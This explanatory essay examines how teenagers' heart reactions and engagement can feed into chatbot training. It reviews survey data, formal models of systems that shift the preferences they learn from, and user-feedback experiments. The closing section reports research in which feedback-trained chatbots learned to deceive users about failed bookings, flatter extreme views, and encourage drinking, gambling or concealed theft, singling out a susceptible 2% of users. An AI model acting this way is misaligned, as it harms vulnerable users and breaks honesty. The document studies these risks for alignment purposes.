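# Training AI on adolescents' feedback while their preferences are still forming

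## How teenagers' reactions can enter a model's training

A chatbot's maker first trains a language model to predict text from a very large collection of documents, then trains it further on people's judgements of its replies, so that it produces more of what people approve of. Those judgements have often come from paid raters, but companies can also use the public's reactions, as Meta has done with the heart emojis that people leave on its chatbot's messages. Some of these users are adolescents. They may respond to reward differently from adults, and their tastes and values are still changing, so a chatbot that learns from their approval may also influence what they come to approve of. Nobody appears to have published a study that trains a model on real adolescents' feedback and measures the result, so the argument relies on evidence about its separate steps, some of them measured and others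 inferred.

An invented example shows where a teenager's reactions can enter a model's training. Maya, who is 14, tells a chatbot that her best friend has stopped answering her messages. The chatbot replies that she deserves better friends and that it will always be there for her. Maya reacts to the reply with a heart emoji, keeps typing for another twenty minutes, and comes back the next evening.

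### From a heart to a training set

Maya's heart is explicit feedback, a judgement a user gives deliberately, like a thumbs-up or a rating. The twenty minutes and the return visit are implicit feedback, also called engagement signals, which is behaviour that a company may read as approval even though the user didn't intend it as a judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's work with hearts, classes them as implicit too. It also lists signals that a company could use instead of hearts, including whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of their next message, and whether they return the next day. Earlier bots, described in *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), learned partly from users' laughter and the sentiment of their messages, both of which correlated with upvotes and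 downvotes.

First, the company's servers log the heart with the reply it belongs to and the conversation that led up to it. Meta's users left hearts on only about one in a thousand of the chatbot's messages. Meta still chose them as a training signal because it had enough users to collect plenty of them and because they are easy to interpret as positive. People who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active in their second week, so a company can choose even an explicit signal partly because it is linked to engagement.

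The company can then filter out spam, personal details, dangerous conversations, or accounts it believes belong to minors, depending on its own rules and the law. Filtering is hard to do well. Han and colleagues noticed that users seldom heart a refusal, even an appropriate one, so training on hearts biases a model against refusing. They tried to remove such examples with an automatic safety filter but gained little. They kept most of the data as it was and relied on a separate safety score later in the process. They do not report the users' ages.

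If Maya's heart is kept, it becomes one row in a dataset, containing up to ten turns of earlier conversation, her latest message, the reply, and a label of 1. A reply without a heart is labeled 0, whether the user disliked it or liked it without marking it. Han and colleagues assembled a million such rows and oversampled those with hearts until they made up a tenth of the total.

### From the training set to a new chatbot

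The company cannot ask Maya about every reply a chatbot might write, so it trains a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies people will approve of. The training method depends on the form of the feedback.

Paid raters usually see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The standard method for such pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each reply a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

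P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If the reward model scores reply A at 1.5 and reply B at 0.5, the formula gives A a probability of 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or about 0.73, of being chosen. If the rater chooses A, training raises A's score and lowers B's by a small step proportional to 0.27, the difference between 1 and the predicted probability. If the rater chooses B, training lowers A's score and raises B's by a larger step, proportional to 0.73. Adding ten points to both scores would change none of this, because the formula depends only on the difference between them.

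Maya saw one reply, so there is no pair to compare. For single reactions a company can use a yes/no classifier, which turns one score s into the probability of a heart:

P(heart) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

A score of −2.2 gives a probability of about 0.10. Training changes the score in proportion to the gap between this prediction and what happened, so a heart pushes it up in proportion to 0.90 and the absence of one pushes it down in proportion to 0.10. One heart therefore balances nine replies without one, and the score settles where its probability equals the share of similar replies that earned hearts. The calculation doesn't include why a person pressed the heart. Maya may have liked one sentence, the whole conversation, or the feeling of having told someone.

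Reactions to single replies may be able to replace paired comparisons as training data. Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired judgements, removed one reply from each pair, and trained a classifier on the rest. Its accuracy in picking the preferred reply was only 3% lower than that of a model trained on the full pairs. However, the labels still came from deliberate comparisons, so the study tested the format of the data, not whether a heart reaction is as good a judgement as a rater's choice.

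Next the company trains the chatbot to score well on the reward model. The chatbot writes several replies to a message (four, in Meta's case), the reward model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from moving too far from its starting point, and the company usually trains it on scores from other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, at the same time. Training a model to produce outputs that score well on human judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

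The company then tests the new version on a random share of users, releases it if the results look good, and can begin collecting reactions again. The process can then become a loop. Maya now talks to a chatbot that training has tilted very slightly towards replies like the one she hearted, and her next heart records her response to that tilted version. Her own contribution is tiny. Training picks up patterns across many users, so the effect depends on how many users are like her and whether they react alike.

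### How many teenagers, and what they use chatbots for

Few teenagers are likely to be among the paid raters. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes the people behind RLHF data as often crowdworkers, technology workers and university students. It gives no ages, but these are mostly adult groups. Teenagers' reactions enter training mainly through their use of the product, often without a reliable record of their age. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, yet a survey of 1,211 young Americans in Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) found that nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used one. Some chatbots do not require an account. According to Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 44% of AI users aged 9 to 17 reach AI through a school computer or tablet and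 26% through a shared family device, where the person typing may not be the account holder.

The best-known figures on chatbot use by teenagers aged 13 to 17 come from a survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Pew published the results in two reports, which cover the same respondents and so don't show a trend. According to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*, the December 2025 report found that more than a quarter of teenagers used chatbots daily, and over half of those daily users did so several times a day or more. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% had used chatbots to look for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork, 47% for fun and 16% for casual conversation.

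Other surveys focus on feelings. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) asked about mental health advice in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, published in JAMA Pediatrics. In *Generative AI in Uncertain Times*, supported by TikTok and a video-game trade body, Powers-O'Brien and Rochman (2025) surveyed only teenagers who already used generative AI. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covers a survey of students by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity.

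| Survey | Sample and date | Had used a chatbot | Had used AI for feelings or support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers-O'Brien and Rochman | 1,000 users of generative AI aged 15–18, July–August 2025 | Users only | 42% had talked about their feelings |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | 64% | 12% had sought emotional support or advice |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 aged 12–21, November 2025 | Not given | 19.2% had sought mental health advice |
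| Common Sense Media | 1,204 aged 9–17, March 2026 | 71% at 13–15, 77% at 16–17 | Of AI users, 39% at 13–15 and 48% at 16–17 had discussed feelings or personal problems |
| NPR, on the JED survey | 5,500 students aged 9–17, published October 2026 | 90% | Nearly two-thirds used it for schoolwork and also for company or in distress |

Pew and Common Sense Media report similar overall use, with somewhere between two-thirds and three-quarters of American teenagers having tried a chatbot. JED's figure is higher for a younger group, perhaps because it reached students through schools. The surveys disagree on emotional use, probably in large part because they word the question differently and count different groups. Common Sense Media's percentages cover only AI users. As shares of everyone the same age, they are roughly 35% and 44%, still about three times Pew's figure or more. Common Sense Media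 also asked about "discussing your feelings or personal problems", which is broader than Pew's "emotional support or advice", and it asked half a year later. The timing may matter, since RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the share seeking mental health advice at 13.1% a year before McBain and colleagues found 19.2%. The 19.2% includes young adults, who used chatbots this way more often than under-18s, so the share among teenagers was lower.

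Teenagers use AI for homework far more often than they confide in it, but Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in conversations about bonding with the AI, in recommendations and in personal writing. If teenagers behave like Meta's users in general, a conversation like Maya's is more likely to get a heart than one about an algebra problem, and emotional conversations will make up a larger share of the reward model's positive examples than of teenagers' use.

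In Common Sense Media's survey, 71% of the young people answered correctly that chatbots might use what people tell them for training, though only 24% were sure of it.

### Three ways for the training to go wrong

Training on Maya's heart could fail through misreporting, through influence or through pooling. The three can occur together, but they call for different evidence.

Misreporting means that the signal is wrong about what the teenager wants now. Maya might want to repair the friendship but heart the reply because it flattered her. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and a reward model that treats every heart as evidence of what the user wants can end up rewarding it. Young people's own ratings may be affected too. In the JAMA Pediatrics survey, 92% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot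 called it somewhat or very helpful, but RAND notes that the figure may reflect flattery more than the quality of the advice. Engagement signals have a similar weakness. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that 47% of teenagers use AI at least weekly, while only 11% of teenage users enjoy it "a lot". They may return because it is useful, so a company cannot treat a return visit as a sign of enjoyment. To detect misreporting, a researcher would compare the signal with the same teenager's considered opinion.

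Influence is a different problem because the feedback can be accurate. Suppose that after some months of such conversations, Maya wants reassurance more than an honest account of the quarrel. Her hearts now accurately reflect what she wants, but the chatbot helped to produce those wants, so measuring them better would not reveal the problem. A researcher would need to know how her preferences would have developed without the chatbot (the inaction baseline), and at 14 they would have changed a good deal anyway. Fischer, Harrison and Figueroa (2026), in *AI Is Changing Teens' Lives*, warn of AI's "subtle influence on values, expectations and decision-making" at this age. They draw on interviews and discussions with dozens of teenagers and developers, which gives researchers reason to look for the effect but does not measure it. A chatbot could also shift a preference by accident, as a book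 or a friend might. Training is an additional concern only if the replies that shift preferences also tend to score higher.

Pooling teenagers' reactions with adults' can change the replies adults get. A company that fits one reward model to all its users averages their reactions, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object to RLHF in general on the ground that such averaging erases conflicting preferences. In an invented example, a model sends 1,000 gushing replies and 1,000 plain ones, and teenagers receive 200 of each. The teenagers heart 30% of the gushing replies and 7% of the plain ones, while the adults heart 5% and 7%. The gushing replies earn 100 hearts in total and the plain ones 70, so training favours gushing for all users, although the adults, four-fifths of the audience, hearted the plain replies more often. Han and colleagues do not break hearts down by age, so outsiders cannot tell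 from their paper whether teenagers differ from adults in this way. The reward model also takes the conversation as input, so it may learn to score replies differently when users talk about school, which would weaken the effect but not necessarily remove it.

Averaging over reactions also gives more weight to people who react more, unless the company corrects for it. Daily users have more chances to leave a heart than occasional ones, and Common Sense Media found that 54% of daily AI users aged 9 to 17 felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. The survey doesn't show whether loneliness leads to use or use to loneliness, but in either case the lonelier children's reactions may count for more. Removing minors' data would exclude those reactions, but Maya would still be talking to the chatbot, which would then be tuned to get hearts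 from adults.

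## Formal models of a system that changes the preferences it learns from

The formulas behind a reward model have no term for changes in a person's preferences. If a teenager leaves a heart on one chatbot reply in March and another in September, both go into the same dataset as evidence of the same preferences, even if six months of talking to the chatbot have altered what she likes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a model in which a person's preferences can change and the system can cause the change. They used it to work out what common training methods reward.

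### A model with a changeable person

These models start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over the horizon H, the number of steps included in the total.

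Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how the person judges the system, such as tastes, beliefs or mood. In the resulting dynamic-reward Markov decision process, an action can change the person as well as the outside world:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = probability that the state becomes s′ and the person becomes θ′

Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), so a single step can have several scores, one for each version of the person. "Maximise reward" therefore doesn't determine a best policy until somebody decides which versions' scores count.

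Their main example is Bob, whose system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His scores depend on which Bob is judging:

| Action | Natural Bob | Bob the conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose each step counts at the score Bob gives it at the time. The first act of influence scores −100, each later one scores 100, and each step of inaction scores 10. Over H steps, constant influence totals 100(H − 2) and inaction totals 10H. Inaction is ahead over two steps, 20 to 0, but influence is ahead over three, 100 to 30, and its lead grows by 90 with each further step.

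Natural Bob would want the system never to show him this material, even if he came to believe it, while Bob the conspiracy theorist would always want to see it. Which version of a person should have authority is a philosophical question that cannot be answered from the numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for a second story, in which an AI trainer nudges a tired woman to exercise and she welcomes the nudges once she has more energy. Many people would approve of this system but object to the first.

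### Influence compared with doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues define influence against the inaction baseline, which in their model is the course that θ would take if the system always did nothing. A policy π influences the person if it alters the probabilities of the possible courses:

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | do nothing)

A training objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it influences the person in this sense. The definition requires no plan or intention. Influence can be a side effect of something else the objective rewards, so the definition can apply to a chatbot that has no representation of Maya's future.

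Their Theorem 1 gives a condition under which the incentive must appear. It covers a simple case with two cognitive states, no randomness, and no way back once the person has changed. Let r̄ be the average reward per step in the very long run, with each step scored by the person as they are at that step. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, starting after the influence) − max r̄(π₀, starting before it) > ε

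where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never influence the person. Then, for a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises this kind of reward influences the person.

The proof works because changing the person takes a fixed number of steps and incurs a fixed loss. Over a long enough run, that loss averages out to almost nothing per step, while the advantage of having changed the person stays above ε at every step. If Bob's conversion were permanent, the two averages would be 100 and 10, and the opening loss of 100 would soon stop mattering. In the example he reverts when the system stops, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, though the calculation leads to the same conclusion. The theorem gives no figure for how long the horizon must be, and it concerns the best possible policies, which real training may never produce.

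### Why no horizon is safe

A short horizon can prevent some kinds of influence but encourage others. A system with a horizon of two steps would leave Bob alone, but a short-sighted recommender serves clickbait, because a misleading headline gets a click today and loses the user's trust only later. A recommender with a longer horizon may avoid clickbait, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon also gives a system time for slower kinds of influence, such as building a habit, that were previously impossible or not worthwhile.

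The same kind of influence can become optimal and then stop being optimal as the horizon grows. In one case that Carroll and colleagues constructed, changing the person takes two steps that lose reward, and the reward afterwards starts high and falls by one each step. Influence is impossible at a horizon of one, suboptimal from two to five, optimal from six to fifteen, and suboptimal again from sixteen. A designer would therefore create the incentive by lengthening the horizon from four to ten or by shortening it from twenty to ten.

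A company may also be optimising over a longer horizon than it realises, even if its system picks one item at a time. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user's whole session would last. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a company repeatedly shows the videos with the longest predicted sessions and retrains the predictor on what users then did, it converges on the policy that explicit long-horizon training would have found, provided that the predictions are accurate and the environment stays the same. Real systems meet neither condition fully. Still, a chatbot company is optimising over at least a day if it scores single replies by whether the user came back the next day, which is one of the signals that Han and colleagues list.

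Earlier experiments found another way for long-term incentives to enter. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learning systems that change the data they will later receive. For instance, a recommender that has to predict clicks can do better by improving its predictions or by making its users more predictable. They call the incentive to change the data hidden if the learner does not act on it, and they devised a test of when it stays hidden. At each step, a learner can give up half a point of reward to gain a full point at the next step. A learner that counts only present reward should never make this trade.

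Simple learners passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, large populations often failed. Each learner was as short-sighted as before, but the copying favoured those whose earlier actions happened to improve their later results. In a toy news recommender, population-based training raised accuracy and made users' interests drift faster and further. The researchers had built some drift into their simulated users, so the experiment shows only that the copying increased it. They also tried moving learners between environments so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

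Chatbot companies do something comparable when they test several versions on users and release the one with the best results. Even if every version learned only from single replies, selecting for retention could favour the version that had made its users keener to return.

### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

If no planning horizon removes the system's incentive to change a person's preferences, a designer can instead change which version of the person does the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives.

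Real-time reward scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step. Optimizing it leads the system to convert Bob, and can even produce a policy that no version of the person wants. In another example, a person in their natural state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while in the influenced state they score them at 25 and 20. The person prefers inaction by five points in both states, but the highest-scoring policy over a long horizon influences them almost throughout, because both actions score higher in the influenced state. A chatbot trained this way would earn more reward by putting users in a state where they heart more messages of every kind.

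The final reward objective scores the whole history by the preferences the person has at the end, on the reasoning that people judge better in hindsight. Earlier objections therefore don't affect the score. Under this objective, Bob's system would convert him even with a horizon of one step, because Bob would give the conversion 100 points once converted.

Initial reward evaluates outcomes using only the person's judgement at the start. Although the person's later opinions don't affect this reward, maximising it can produce lock-in, in which a system keeps a person in a state they would otherwise have left. For example, a therapy chatbot that maximised what its user endorsed on the first day would keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that he might have come to question. Retraining the chatbot later might not help, because he could endorse the same thoughts again.

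The same objective can also push a person away from their original preferences. In an example borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. A system that served this ambition would turn him into a poet who hates poetry and rates each further step at −10.

Natural-shift reward scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that point if the system had not acted. It allows only for growth that would have happened anyway. It still produces the unhappy poet, because the man would have gone on wanting to write if left alone.

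Constrained real-time reward allows only policies under which the person develops exactly as they would if the system did nothing. This rules out influence, but in most of the paper's examples the only policy left is to do nothing. It would also forbid a tutor from improving a pupil's judgement.

Myopic reward counts the next step alone. It leaves natural Bob in peace, keeps a converted Bob converted, and serves clickbait.

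Privileged reward uses the preferences of one version of the person, perhaps a calmer or better-informed one, as the correct standard. Somebody has to choose that version, and the poet's case shows that serving one version of a person can create another who suffers as a result.

The last objective, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among those policies, it selects one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. It works for someone stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher if every possible version of them agrees that staying stuck is worst, but for Bob it permits only inaction.

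Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful in some settings. Their examples prove that these failures can occur but don't show how common they would be.

### The eight objectives applied to a 13-year-old

An invented example shows what changes when the person is growing up. Leo, who is 13, shows his stories to a chatbot. In each of three years it can praise them, criticise them frankly, or stay silent. If it criticises him or stays silent in the first year, he becomes a serious writer at 14 and wants criticism. If it praises him that year, he becomes dependent on praise. Whichever he is at 14, he remains. Silence always scores 0, and the other scores are:

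| Leo's state | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Child, at 13 | 5 | −8 |
| Serious writer | −4 | 6 |
| Dependent on praise | 10 | −10 |

Each objective then has a best policy:

| Objective | At 13, 14 and 15 | Total score | Leo at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Praise, praise, praise | 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 | Dependent |
| Final | Praise, praise, praise | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Dependent |
| Initial | Praise, praise, praise | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | Dependent |
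| Natural-shift | Praise, criticism, criticism | 5 + 6 + 6 = 17 | Dependent and miserable |
| Constrained | Silence, criticism, criticism | 0 + 6 + 6 = 12 | Writer |
| Myopic | Praise, praise, praise | Each year separately: 5, 10, 10 | Dependent |
| Privileged (the writer judges) | Criticism, criticism, criticism | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | Writer, after an unhappy year |
| ParetoUD | Silence, silence, silence | 0 | Writer, without any help |

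Optimizing for initial reward preserves a childish preference. Leo wanted praise at 13, so the chatbot supplies it for three years and he never outgrows wanting it. Optimizing for final reward lets the chatbot shape his preferences without restriction, because once Leo is dependent, he approves of everything that made him so. His approval is sincere, and a survey at 15 would count him as a satisfied user.

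The constrained objective seems to give the best result, but only because the example specifies how Leo would have developed without the chatbot, which a real designer wouldn't know. That baseline changes quickly at his age, and nobody can observe it once he has used the chatbot. Comparing him with his younger self would be misleading, because influence can be harmful by keeping preferences the same when they would otherwise have changed. Leo liked praise at 13 and still likes it at 15, so the chatbot that made him dependent would appear to have changed him very little, while the one that stayed silent at first would appear to have transformed him.

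A researcher could instead follow similar teenagers who didn't use the chatbot. This would estimate how preferences change on average in that group, but not how Leo's would have changed without the chatbot. The researcher would also have to decide what counts as "doing nothing". A teenager who didn't use this chatbot might talk to a friend, watch videos or use a different chatbot, and each would give a different baseline. Carroll and colleagues assume that a do-nothing action exists but acknowledge that it is hard to specify in practice.

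### When engagement reveals impulse

All eight objectives assume that a score at least reflects what some version of the person prefers. Behaviour may not reflect even that. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model users whose preferences stay fixed but conflict. In their example, a guest eats a whole bowl of crisps, and the host might conclude that the guest wants more when the guest would rather the host took the bowl away.

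The model gives each user two decision-makers. An impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user carries on automatically. Otherwise a thoughtful self decides whether to stay, and the authors treat its preferences as the user's real ones. Let v be the average value of an item to the thoughtful self while its interest lasts, and W the value of doing something else. After each item, the thoughtful self is still interested with probability q, and the impulsive self carries on with probability p, which the authors call the content's "moreishness". Then:

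Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when the thoughtful self benefits from the session. The second covers the time after the thoughtful self has had enough, when the impulsive self continues and the user loses W with every item. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away altogether.

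When v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, an average session with no moreishness (p = 0) lasts 5 items and brings a benefit of 5. At p = 0.5 it lasts 6 items and the benefit falls to 4. At p = 5/6 it lasts 10 items and the benefit is zero, and at any higher p the user abruptly quits. But a platform could also reach 10 items by offering more sustained interest, with q = 0.9 and p = 0, and the benefit would then be 10. The platform cannot tell from session length alone which has happened.

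In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, moreish content can be good for users if it becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish. With the first set of numbers and an item value of 2 + p, the benefit peaks at about 6.5, when sessions average just over 6 items. A platform that maximised engagement would lengthen sessions to about 14.5 items, where the benefit is again zero. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform wants to benefit its users, so the harm comes from inferring preferences from behaviour rather than from greed.

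This is a formal version of misreporting. Maya's twenty minutes of typing could come from a conversation she values or from one she finds hard to leave. The thoughtful self in the model foresees how a visit will go and stays away if it isn't worth it, so the expected benefit never falls below zero. A teenager who misjudged this would not have that protection. The model leaves p as a free parameter, so experiments would have to determine whether it is higher in adolescence. The model also assumes that p does not grow with use, which is one reason the paper distinguishes moreishness from addiction.

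### Attempts to remove the incentive

Before the eight objectives, researchers had tried two remedies on recommender systems, both of which depend on an estimate of how users would have developed otherwise. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of what users saw and chose, then used it to predict how a recommender would shift users' preferences before its release. They approximated natural development by predicting how preferences would change if users saw random items. They then rewarded a recommender for engagement and for choosing items that users would have valued under their initial preferences and under their naturally developed ones.

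They tested this on simulated users whose choices became more predictable, and so more profitable, in certain regions of taste:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty shifted users' preferences towards ones that produced more engagement, and served them items that had slightly negative value under their original preferences. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%. It kept most of its benefit when the researchers trained the recommender on a learned model of users, as a company would probably have to, instead of directly on the simulated users. However, the penalised system did well on measures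 it had been trained on, and the researchers had chosen a setting in which the incentive to manipulate would be visible.

The method also transfers badly to teenagers and chatbots. A chatbot that gave random replies would be useless for modelling life without a chatbot, whereas a feed of random videos at least still works as a feed. The term for initial preferences would also penalise changes in Leo's preferences that come with growing up.

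*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes an objective that counts an action's direct effect on reward but not the effect it has by changing the person's preferences. It scores each action as though those preferences were what they would have been after a default action, so the system gains nothing by changing them.

This removes the incentive to change preferences, but they may still change as a side effect. Leo's result under natural-shift reward, which Carroll and colleagues class as the same kind of objective, is an example. The chatbot praises him at 13 because he enjoys it then, and he becomes dependent even though the chatbot gets no credit for making him so. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition they call stability, which requires that unintended influence be unlikely to do harm. They suggest that people's political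 beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically and hear from many sides. It is harder to assume that a 13-year-old's picture of himself is stable. They also note that, beyond a single step, experiments cannot identify the quantities their objective needs, so a designer would have to trust a model of how people change.

### How well the models fit training on hearts

Training on heart reactions is simpler than what most of the formal models describe, because it pools many people's reactions to single replies. The models mostly follow one person over many steps and assume that the designer knows the person's scores and the rules by which the person changes. They also add up scores across different versions of that person, which assumes that ten points mean the same to each version.

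Carroll and colleagues compare several forms of chatbot training with the objectives they define. If a step is a whole reply, standard RLHF resembles myopic reward. If a step is a single word or fragment, it looks more like final reward, because the rater judges after reading the whole reply, which may have swayed or flattered them. Training over entire conversations would resemble real-time reward if it used thumbs-up marks given during the conversation, and final reward if it used one rating at the end.

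The myopic comparison best fits training on hearts given to single replies. Such training does not reward a chatbot for displeasing a user now to get more hearts later, so it would not produce Bob's conversion, which begins with a loss of 100. It could produce Leo's, because the praise that makes him dependent later also pleases him immediately. In these models, the risk therefore comes from replies that teenagers like at the time and that also change what they like. If such replies exist, repeated training on new hearts could reinforce the effect even without a long-term objective.

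The comparison assumes that the conversation reveals the user's cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues argue that when it doesn't, the reward model learns a mixture of the preferences of different people, and of the same people in different states. Training on that mixture amounts to privileged reward, with a composite judge who matches no actual person. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) draws a similar distinction in its account of earlier work. Preference learning in theory optimises for an average when the type of user is hidden, but it can learn to target susceptible people when traits are visible. A teenager's age may be visible in one conversation and hidden in the next, so both could happen in the same product.

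Personalised chatbots would be closer to the original model, because one system would learn from one person over months. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours such systems but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts a user's preferences in a commercially or politically useful direction and then appears only to serve them. The paper argues that this could happen but does not measure whether it does. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), designers deliberately try to change how people express preferences so that the feedback fits the formula the training algorithm assumes.

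*Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on the dynamic-reward model and accepts that no objective is correct until somebody decides which of a person's changing preferences should count. It proposes that part of designers' job is to govern how people's evaluations develop, instead of treating that development as a disturbance to the data. For a chatbot used by teenagers, designers would have to decide what kind of development it should leave room for.

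The danger from single replies also depends on whether reward models favour replies that could change people for the worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives formal conditions under which a bias in preference data carries over to the reward model and then shifts the chatbot's behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested an existing preference model, about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, that its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers generated several replies to each prompt and kept the one that scored highest, so generating more replies selected more strongly for what the model preferred. The highest-scoring reply sometimes risked weakening the user's independence when safer ones were available, but the model showed no strong preference for such replies, although raw user feedback had suggested that it might. The prompts were synthetic,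 and a model trained on hearts alone, without training for honesty and harmlessness, might favour these replies more.

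## Experiments that train chatbots on user feedback

Two groups have trained chatbots directly on users' approval and published what the chatbots learned. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to study advice about drugs and violence without exposing anyone to it. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in a susceptible minority while treating other users properly. Meta trained a chatbot on real users' heart reactions, and the effects were milder, with the chatbot becoming more cheerful and saying goodbye too often.

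### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Another language model simulated the users. The researchers told it what a user wanted, showed it the chatbot's reply, and asked it to predict the user's rating from 1 to 10.

They trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single replies marked good or bad, such as with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In each round, the chatbot held 160 conversations and the simulated users rated them. The ten highest-rated conversations were treated as thumbs-up and the ten lowest-rated as thumbs-down. Training then made the chatbot more likely to give replies like those in the top ten and less likely to give replies like those in the bottom ten, and the new version began the next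 round. The chatbot learned directly from the ratings, without a separate reward model.

The experiment had four settings:

| Setting | What the user brings | What earns approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A problem such as drinking, gambling or violent urges | Support for the harmful behaviour | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | A request for a flight, hotel, table or event, which always fails because of an error the user can't see | Hearing nothing about the error | To pretend the booking had worked, or to put the user off making it |
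| Action advice | Doubts about trying something harmful for the first time | A good experience after trying it, which raises later ratings | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, every simulated user gave gameable feedback, meaning approval that a chatbot can obtain by harmful means. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem considered selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. Models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful, even one that was more than three times as large as the original model.

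Some of this is artificial, since real booking tools usually work and people who try something harmful don't reliably enjoy it. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge and didn't try to estimate how often it would. They give several reasons why real feedback might be gameable, including that people like validation and often rate a reply before its bad effects appear. Both reasons could apply to Maya's heart.

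### How a chatbot learned to target 2% of users

Probably not everyone who confides in a chatbot wants encouragement to drink, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of gameable and non-gameable users. The two groups rewarded different responses. In conversations about overspending, for example, gameable users wanted the chatbot to approve of their spending, while the others wanted it to tell them to stop. The chatbot could also read background notes, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

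The researchers had thus made some users gameable and given the chatbot a clue to which ones. During training, the chatbot learned to identify these users from the clue, even when they were only 2% of all users. It encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

An invented example shows why targeting pays. Suppose that encouragement earns a rating of 9 from gameable users and 2 from the others, while honest advice earns 3 and 8. If 2% of users are gameable, the average ratings are:

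| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14 |
| Gives everyone honest advice | 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.90 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02 |

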